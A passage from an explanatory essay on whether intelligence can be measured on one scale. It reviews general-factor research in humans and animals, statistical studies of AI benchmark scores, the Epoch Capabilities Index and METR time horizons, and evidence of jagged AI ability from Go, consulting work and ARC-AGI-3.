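Mutualism and process overlap both offer explanations for this pattern. In process overlap theory, weak executive processes limit a person's performance on every test, while someone with strong executive processes is limited more by specific skills. So if the pattern is real, a single number describes the most able people least well. Extending the pattern to machines would be risky, but the pattern does not support the idea that minds become more uniform as they become more capable.

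### Other species

Evidence for a general factor is patchier in animals than in humans. Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 38% of the variance in their performance. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed the literature in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* and judged that recent studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. But they argued that researchers still have to show that the statistical factor is general intelligence, particularly in primates. A calm or hungry animal, for instance, may do well on many tasks because it is more willing to take part.

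Not every study finds a single factor. Herrmann and colleagues (2010) gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. It took two factors to explain the chimpanzees' results, one of them for spatial tasks, and three to explain the children's.

Even a clear general factor in both mice and chimpanzees would not put the two species on one scale. Each factor describes how members of one species differ from each other, and the tests that separate clever mice from slow ones may not be the ones on which chimpanzees outperform mice. Kelly's squirrels could have a strong general factor and still remember more buried acorns than any person. Comparing species requires a common set of tasks, and the problem of choosing those tasks remains.

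### Whether more ability brings more invention

The discovery claim depends on a link between intelligence and invention. The best evidence that this link continues at high levels of ability comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. This evidence counts against the view that ability helps only up to a threshold, perhaps an IQ of 120, after which personality and opportunity matter more.

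Stanley's team gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an admissions test for students about to enter university. Very able children get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores varied widely. The researchers then followed those in the top 1% for decades. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) reported on 1,650 of them about forty years after testing. The group had published 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents, or about 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents per person. A few prolific people can raise these averages a good deal.

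Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) tracked 1,975 participants in this top 1% for 20 years and found that higher scores at 13 predicted more doctorates, patents and tenured posts at leading universities. So there was no sign that higher scores stopped predicting achievement above the cutoff for the top 1%. In a sample of 2,409, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2007) found that the total score predicted creative achievement in general, but the gap between mathematical and verbal scores predicted its kind. Participants who were stronger in mathematics were more likely to earn patents, and those who were stronger verbally were more likely to write novels.

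These children were a selected group, and their later success could partly reflect their families or schools. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen, 2017) examined this by linking Finnish military conscripts' cognitive test scores to patent records and data on their parents. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even after the study adjusted for parental income and education, and the relationship also held between brothers close in age. IQ had a larger effect on becoming an inventor than on becoming a doctor or lawyer.

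But the Finnish data also show that ability alone was not enough. A high score raised a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father was richer, which suggests that some talented men from poorer families never got the opportunity.

More able people therefore seem to invent more, at least within the human range. This supports the claim that greater intelligence brings more discovery, but not the claim that discovery would be unlimited. Patents are partly a race, and an inventor who finishes first may prevent a rival from patenting the same device a month later. If everyone became equally more able, society might therefore gain fewer inventions than comparisons between individuals imply. These inventors also relied on the tools, colleagues and knowledge of their time, so the studies cannot show what would happen if ability rose enormously and everything else stayed the same.

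IQ scores provide no basis for forecasting what a machine far more intelligent than any human could do. Test designers set the average at 100 and define other scores by how rare they are, so an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. On the usual scale, a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the number of people alive. Nobody can calibrate a test at that level or measure how inventive such people would be.

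## Statistical studies of AI benchmark scores

Whether one number can rank AI models as well as it ranks people depends on how closely the models' abilities are correlated. Researchers have checked this by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then looking for a general factor with the methods psychologists use on people.

The earliest studies found different numbers of factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found one general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. According to Krakauer, it accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac described it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of an ability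 to solve unfamiliar problems.

Part of the disagreement is about method. Zhu (2026) argues in *One Capability or Many?* that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. One strict rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the corresponding factors in random data of the same size. Maimon and colleagues (2026) applied more permissive rules to the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors.

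### One large factor and a little more

Studies of newer models have also found one large factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis that finds the weighted totals capturing the most variation in the scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it reflects how well a model does on benchmarks in general.

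The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. Models that scored high on it did well at tasks such as operating a computer, but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the five lowest were from OpenAI, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". Epoch filled in missing scores using the models with the most similar results, which may have made the data look tidier than they are.

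Zhu's study uses a leaderboard that the company Artificial Analysis published in July 2026, where one operator tests every model in the same way. Of the 548 entries, 421 had enough scores on twelve benchmarks to qualify. The main results come from the 96 entries that had all twelve scores, and the study does not fill in missing scores. Some entries are the same model with different reasoning settings.

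Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The second explained about 8%, below the roughly 13% required to retain it under parallel analysis. Four of the benchmarks simulate paid professional work or multi-step tasks, such as operating a computer through typed commands. Zhu had asked in advance whether these "economic" benchmarks would form a separate factor, and they did not.

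Zhu then withheld each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but unlikely to be chance. It also appeared for most of the non-economic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to professional work. However, the three factors had this advantage only with linear methods. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

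For this set of models, a single number leaves out a little useful information, which might still matter to a buyer choosing between two models with similar averages.

### Adjusting for size and release date

A general factor in AI scores might simply reflect model size, since larger language models tend to do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this on 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the tests still had a good deal in common.

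Kearns nevertheless concluded that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. The main evidence is a revised statistical model in which the single large factor splits into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. This model adds size to the original, but it also rescales the scores so that differences near the top and bottom of the range count for more. When Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have split the factor, not the adjustment for size.

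Companies rarely publish the size of their top models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date explained about half of the differences between models on the leading factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 entries, the estimated change is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

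Krakauer also examined how the factor changed over time in his study of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, removing the time trend cut the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. He then divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks that covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

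| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first all built larger models, so every skill improved together, and later began to specialise. The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separated skill at long reasoning from breadth of knowledge.

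Four models are far too few to establish this. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component's share was 64% or more about one time in twenty, and this happens more often in smaller samples. Parallel analysis did not confirm a second factor in any of the samples large enough to test. Newer models also score close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. The fall from 92% to 80% rests on somewhat more data, but it happened before reasoning models appeared.

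Krakauer also reports that when he subtracts the first component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative. He takes this as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. This alone would make the correlations average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

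### Why the factor may be inflated

Two unrelated skills can correlate across AI models because the models in these studies may have been released years apart. Newer models are better at almost everything because their developers set out to improve everything. Human test-takers in a study, by contrast, are usually about the same age and sit the same tests. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on school arithmetic and 72% on graduate-level science questions. Even if the two tests had nothing else in common, this shared rise over time would make their scores correlate at about 0.58.

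Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These correlations may partly reflect when models were released, rather than a general ability. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to produce similar rankings, since almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Rankings can differ more between tests that cover only a year or so of releases.

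Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If a single capacity had grown steadily since 2019 and produced all the gains, the adjustment would subtract most of it. Zhu makes this point and so doesn't treat the time trend as mere noise. The raw share probably overstates how closely abilities are linked, and the adjusted share may understate it.

Another reason for caution, according to Krakauer, is that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Two models may have similar strengths because they were trained on much the same material, whatever their internal workings. Companies also work to raise their scores on popular benchmarks, and benchmark designers choose questions that are hard but not impossible for current models.

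This choice of questions affects which abilities a factor analysis can detect. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, point out that an ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no differences between models and so no factor. They think that this and the narrow choice of benchmarks explain why studies have found different numbers of factors.

The ADeLe system uses abilities defined in advance. It grades how much each question requires of 18 dimensions, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. It then compares those demands with a model's record to predict whether the model will succeed. In tests of 15 models on unfamiliar types of task, the system gave a question the model got right a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong between 73% and 85% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People still had to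 choose the 18 dimensions, so this method makes the choice of abilities explicit but doesn't avoid it.

Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others, although the ADeLe Team say it is inconsistent to believe both. If every model were much better at chemistry questions than at visual puzzles, and each new model improved on both, one factor would describe the differences between models very well, but each model would still be jagged by human standards. A large general factor among AI models therefore doesn't show that they and humans belong on the same scale.

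### Deep and contingent explanations

Like the human general factor, the AI factor is a pattern in scores that could have more than one cause, and Epoch distinguishes two possibilities. On the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and these abilities rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve them all.

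Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. AI companies' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests this explanation, though a company might buy such data even if training on it improved many other skills.

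Epoch suggests testing whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

Which explanation is correct affects forecasts of discovery. If the deep explanation is right, a model that improves at mathematics and programming should also improve at designing experiments or judging which questions are worth asking. Under the contingent explanation, developers would have to train those skills separately, and some may be hard to train because success takes years to measure.

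### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to summarise AI ability in one number. Epoch AI built it because a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they get nearly everything right, and models released years apart may never have been tested on the same benchmark. The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks and estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models that were tested on several of them.

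It relies on item response theory, a method that test designers use to compare people who answered different questions. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) sets out the formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope, α_b, sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

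Suppose model A scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and model B scores 27%. To recover the difference between capability and difficulty, one takes the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score:

- For A, ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so A is 2 units above the difficulty of the benchmark.
- For B, ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so B is 1 unit below it.

A is therefore 3 units more capable than B. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart. In practice, Epoch has many scores for many models, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit those scores.

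The zero point and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version, and Epoch later rescaled the index so that the same model scores 150. As with IQ, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 50% more capable than one with an ECI of 100.

### The argument that the intervals have no meaning

The essay *No good y-axis* argues that differences on the ECI have no independent meaning, and that the same is true of every other available measure of AI capability. This is a stronger claim than saying that the ECI's zero is arbitrary, because differences on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius, can still be meaningful.

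The logistic curve determines how many units of capability a rise in score represents, and Epoch chose it because it is conventional. Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well. Yet a rise from 50% to 73% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95% on the logistic curve, and more than three times as large a gain on the straight line.

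Suppose, for example, that four successive models take a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Capability on the logistic scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 19 |

Progress is slowing in the scores, steady on the logistic scale, and roughly exponential in the odds. The models are in the same order in all three rows, and one can't tell from the test results which row represents "true" capability. Chalmers's difficulty with rescaling intelligence therefore applies to actual AI measurements as well as hypothetical ones.

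The intervals can also conflict with people's impressions. An early version of the index put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about twice the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found the later step less impressive. Epoch's researchers suggested that they had too little data on the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual. Without an independent measure of capability, nobody can tell whether the index or the impression was wrong.

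Changes in the benchmarks can also hide a slowdown in progress. If each new benchmark is better at detecting small differences between models, scores could keep rising quickly even as the models improve less. The slopes in item response theory are meant to correct for this, but the correction depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

The essay applies this to an apparent acceleration in AI progress around 2024. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, and so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, the index could have risen faster without a matching acceleration in overall ability. The essay describes this evidence as far from conclusive, since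 a real acceleration would also fit the data.

### Time horizons and exponential growth

People who claim that AI is improving exponentially often cite time horizons, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike the ECI, time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice as long as another.

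The essay accepts this, but denies that a doubled horizon means doubled capability. METR's formula has almost the same form as the ECI's:

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here h is the model's time horizon and t is the time the task takes people. Log h represents the model's capability, and log t represents the task's difficulty. In METR's data, completing an additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. So the same progress looks like a fairly straight line when plotted as the share of tasks completed, and an exponential curve when plotted as the horizon in minutes.

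The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication tables may answer in a second a question that takes a child a minute. The same adult might need weeks to learn enough to solve a problem that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student has hundreds of times the adult's mathematical ability.

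If horizons measured capability directly, the routine upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would count as a greater advance than all previous progress in AI, because it raised the horizon by 426 minutes, from 293 to 719. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the upgrade was only about 40% as large as all previous progress, and the estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain. But any exponential curve eventually produces comparisons like this.

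These arguments are compatible with rapid AI progress. If a model's horizon on METR's tasks doubles, it can complete tasks of that kind that take people twice as long, which may matter a great deal to an employer. But exponential growth in the horizon does not imply exponential growth in intelligence, which has no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale for intelligence.

The essay allows that a better scale may be developed. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists eventually developed a theory of temperature that didn't depend on either liquid. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. In the meantime, the essay recommends asking about specific effects, such as security breaches, unemployment or what customers will pay for a better model. For the discovery claim, that would mean counting new drugs or proofs, which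 doesn't require an intelligence scale.

### People and models on one axis, then four

The ECI compares models only with each other. In August 2026, analysts rebuilt the index with nine groups of humans added as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

A single axis of ability fits the scores of people and AI models poorly. Most people get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot rank people above these models on one test and below them on the other. The analysts could place people and models on one axis only by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, and those benchmarks contain much of the evidence against a single axis.

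They then gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted withheld scores much better than the one-axis version did. The analysts named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most, and compared people with the best models available at the time:

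| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics questions | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long practical tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Tests that most models had already mastered | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on recent models |

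On one set of chemistry questions, experts in the field averaged 43% and the best model 81%. The questions reward recall across the whole subject, which few individual chemists have, so the scores are weak evidence of who would do better research.

The number and nature of the axes are also less certain than they appear in the table. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions the analysis produced different axes each time it was run. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new models in a series usually improve on old ones. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four axes. But four of the runs placed the human groups differently, and in those the best models were still below the average adult on abstract puzzles.

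## Experiments where AI systems excel and fail at once

Correlations between benchmarks show how AI models differ, but not where a strong model fails. Experimenters have to look for those failures deliberately. One of the clearest is in the board game Go.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go much better than any person. Their program plays so badly that human amateurs defeat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. Human experts then learned the same strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

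These results form a circle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single number for skill at Go can represent this, because each player's number would have to be higher than the next one's all the way around the circle. KataGo does not strictly dominate an amateur if the opponents include the adversary, because the amateur beats the adversary and KataGo loses to it. KataGo's rating still predicts the result against nearly any ordinary opponent.

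*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on positions in which it had gone wrong. KataGo then never lost to the original adversary, but the adversary won 92% of games after some extra training. The second alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, but a newly trained adversary still won 81% of games against the final version. The third replaced the type of neural network inside the program, which did not help either. Most of the new attacks were variations on the first, and people can easily defend against all of these variations. Some defences made the program harder to beat when it searched further ahead, but none removed the weakness.

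### Consultants working with GPT-4

A 2023 experiment found a similar unevenness in office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., *Organization Science*, 2026) reports on 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some advice on writing prompts.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues had some consultants complete 18 tasks involved in developing a new product and planning how to sell it. They found that those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it. Other consultants analysed a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, in which the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

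The two jobs seemed about equally difficult, so the consultants had no obvious warning that GPT-4 would help with one and mislead them on the other. But because the researchers deliberately chose a second job that GPT-4 would fail at, the results don't show how common such jobs are. The experiment also tested people using GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone, and some errors may have come from consultants trusting a plausible answer too readily.

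### Basic abilities behind the general factor

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) looked for both a general factor and basic failures. It first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, close to Zhu's result from the same company's data.

They then built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use on people, and gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

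- **Raven's matrices.** The test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing and has to work out which pattern completes it.
- **Spatial working memory.** The test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that were empty. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses that were not avoidable errors.
- **Wisconsin card sorting.** The test-taker matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape. The rule changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice and find the new one.

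When the tests were in text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range on all three. Models generally did worse with pictures. On the box-opening test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the experimenters added a text description that contained no new information. People, by contrast, did better with pictures on Raven's matrices. They got about 44% correct with text and 81% with pictures, although the 81% figure comes from an earlier study.

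People and models also made errors for different reasons in the box-opening test. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they had a written record of earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models always had the record but still made errors because they did not use the information correctly. Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easy picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

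Language models show both a large general factor and a shared weakness with pictures. The overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated with that average at only 0.09. Both figures are uncertain because so few models were tested. The human samples were also tiny, and two of the tests limited how long a model could reason before each move. Much of the gap may come from trouble seeing the pictures rather than from poor reasoning, since it nearly disappeared when the best models got the same problem in words.

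### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can master an unfamiliar puzzle game. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

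The score depends on how few actions the system needs. For each level it is:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the human reference player needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25% for that level. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person who solved every game would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that ARC Prize's average human tester scored 48% on the public games. So a model that scores 62.7% is not necessarily worse than an ordinary player.

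In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that relays the game to the model and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to the model. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense older material instead of discarding it.

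| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with no extra reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

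A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, so neither of Astra's figures is its "real" ability. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions, while the adapter shows more fully what Astra can do with the memory tools its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between their scores on the standard harness, 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

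A harness can also raise a score by supplying human knowledge of the task. In an earlier test, a handmade harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out such harnesses but accepts general settings available to every customer. By that standard, Astra's result with the adapter is good evidence that Astra can learn new games.

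Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the games' levels, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

### Mitchell's argument and the case for retesting

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, that puzzling failures have persisted as AI systems have progressed. In one of her examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

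Mitchell thinks such failures arise because language models learn mainly by predicting text, whereas people explore the world and care about the results. She also thinks benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, because the questions may have appeared in the training data and a model can be right for the wrong reason. One network learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from rulers, which doctors tend to place beside suspicious marks. Even a sound benchmark tests tasks separately, whereas a job requires someone to see how they fit together. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

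The best reply is that a failure in one model is poor evidence about its successors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review that does not discuss Mitchell's essay, makes this point about reported limits in general and recommends retesting each one on every new model. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, the best score on the standard harness rose from below 1% in March to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September. Its games also require active exploration, which Mitchell says distinguishes people from language models.

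The reply answers any particular failure, but not the prediction that new ones will appear elsewhere. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) explains that these failures are hard to anticipate because researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires of a large model, or whether the model computes and keeps them. The reply also doesn't address Mitchell's point about jobs, because solving puzzle games is very different from running a radiology department.

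### Whether the gaps are closing

A rising score can reflect preparation for a particular kind of test as well as broader ability. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its score on that test with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic used for training.

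There is some evidence that companies fix their models' weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares companies' successive models category by category and finds that they improve more where they lag behind rivals. Its estimates imply that if a company's old model scored 10 points below the company's usual level in a category, the new one would score about 3.6 points below that level. Part of this improvement may be chance, because a more normal score tends to follow an unusually low one. The study also cannot show whether models are closing their gaps with people, because a weakness shared by every company's models would not appear as a lag.

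The newest models still differ greatly. Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score on its overall index. But it measured a hallucination rate (a tendency to invent false answers) of 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Someone who needed reliable facts would have good reason to prefer Argon.

### Skills that need practice in the world

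In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre would keep getting better at tests without becoming equally capable outside it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed disagrees with the many forecasts that assume AI systems able to do AI research would soon fill in their own gaps.

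Reed starts from the claim that AI models become good at what they practise, which fits Epoch's contingent explanation of the general factor. He points out that companies pay engineers to build separate training exercises, and that an engineer may spend a week on one that corrects a single observed failure. AI models have improved quickly at programming because the internet holds enormous amounts of code, which is the work itself, whereas for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

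In his view, learning more efficiently would not solve the problem because there are often no relevant data to learn from. Simulations would not solve it either, because AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulated business was realistic without trying a real one, and what customers want may be unknown until someone offers them a product. Even in programming, automatic checks are imperfect. Reed notes that on one well-known benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

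The results on ARC-AGI-3 came after Reed's essay, and they count against part of it. Astra learned games it had not seen in fewer actions than most people needed, so lack of practice at a specific task is not always a serious obstacle. But a puzzle game responds immediately to every move and shows clearly when the player has won. Reed's argument is strongest for tasks where feedback is slow or ambiguous, such as treating Alzheimer's disease or managing a large company, and success at puzzle games is weak evidence about those tasks.

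A reader commenting on the essay objects that the ability to generalise may jump suddenly once a model has enough training data. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would be. The reader also expects companies to gather experience from industries where AI is easy to introduce. Reed could accept this, since he thinks superintelligence is possible and denies only that it would come quickly from research inside a data centre.

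People also learn new jobs from reading and limited practice. A machine that learned from experience as efficiently as a person might need only months of real work in each field, and many copies could share what each had learned. The delay Reed predicts could then be fairly short where trials are quick and cheap, but it would be much longer in medicine, where a single trial can take years.

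## Arguments that a superintelligence could invent almost anything quickly

Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent new technologies much faster than people could. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she forecasts that within a year or two they would probably have "truly sci-fi technologies", such as spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light or machines that build objects molecule by molecule. The argument behind forecasts like this has five steps, though few writers set them all out together:

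1. Human intelligence is far below the maximum possible.
2. A better thinker learns more from each observation.
3. Simulation can replace many physical experiments.
4. A better thinker can choose the remaining experiments well and run many of them at once.
5. Therefore, new inventions would come very quickly.

The claim that intelligence can go well beyond the human level, which Kelly doubts in his essay on The Technium, has good support in some fields. Chess and Go programs now play far better than any person. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit in everything else, since the human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. But nobody knows how much room for improvement there is in, say, designing experiments.

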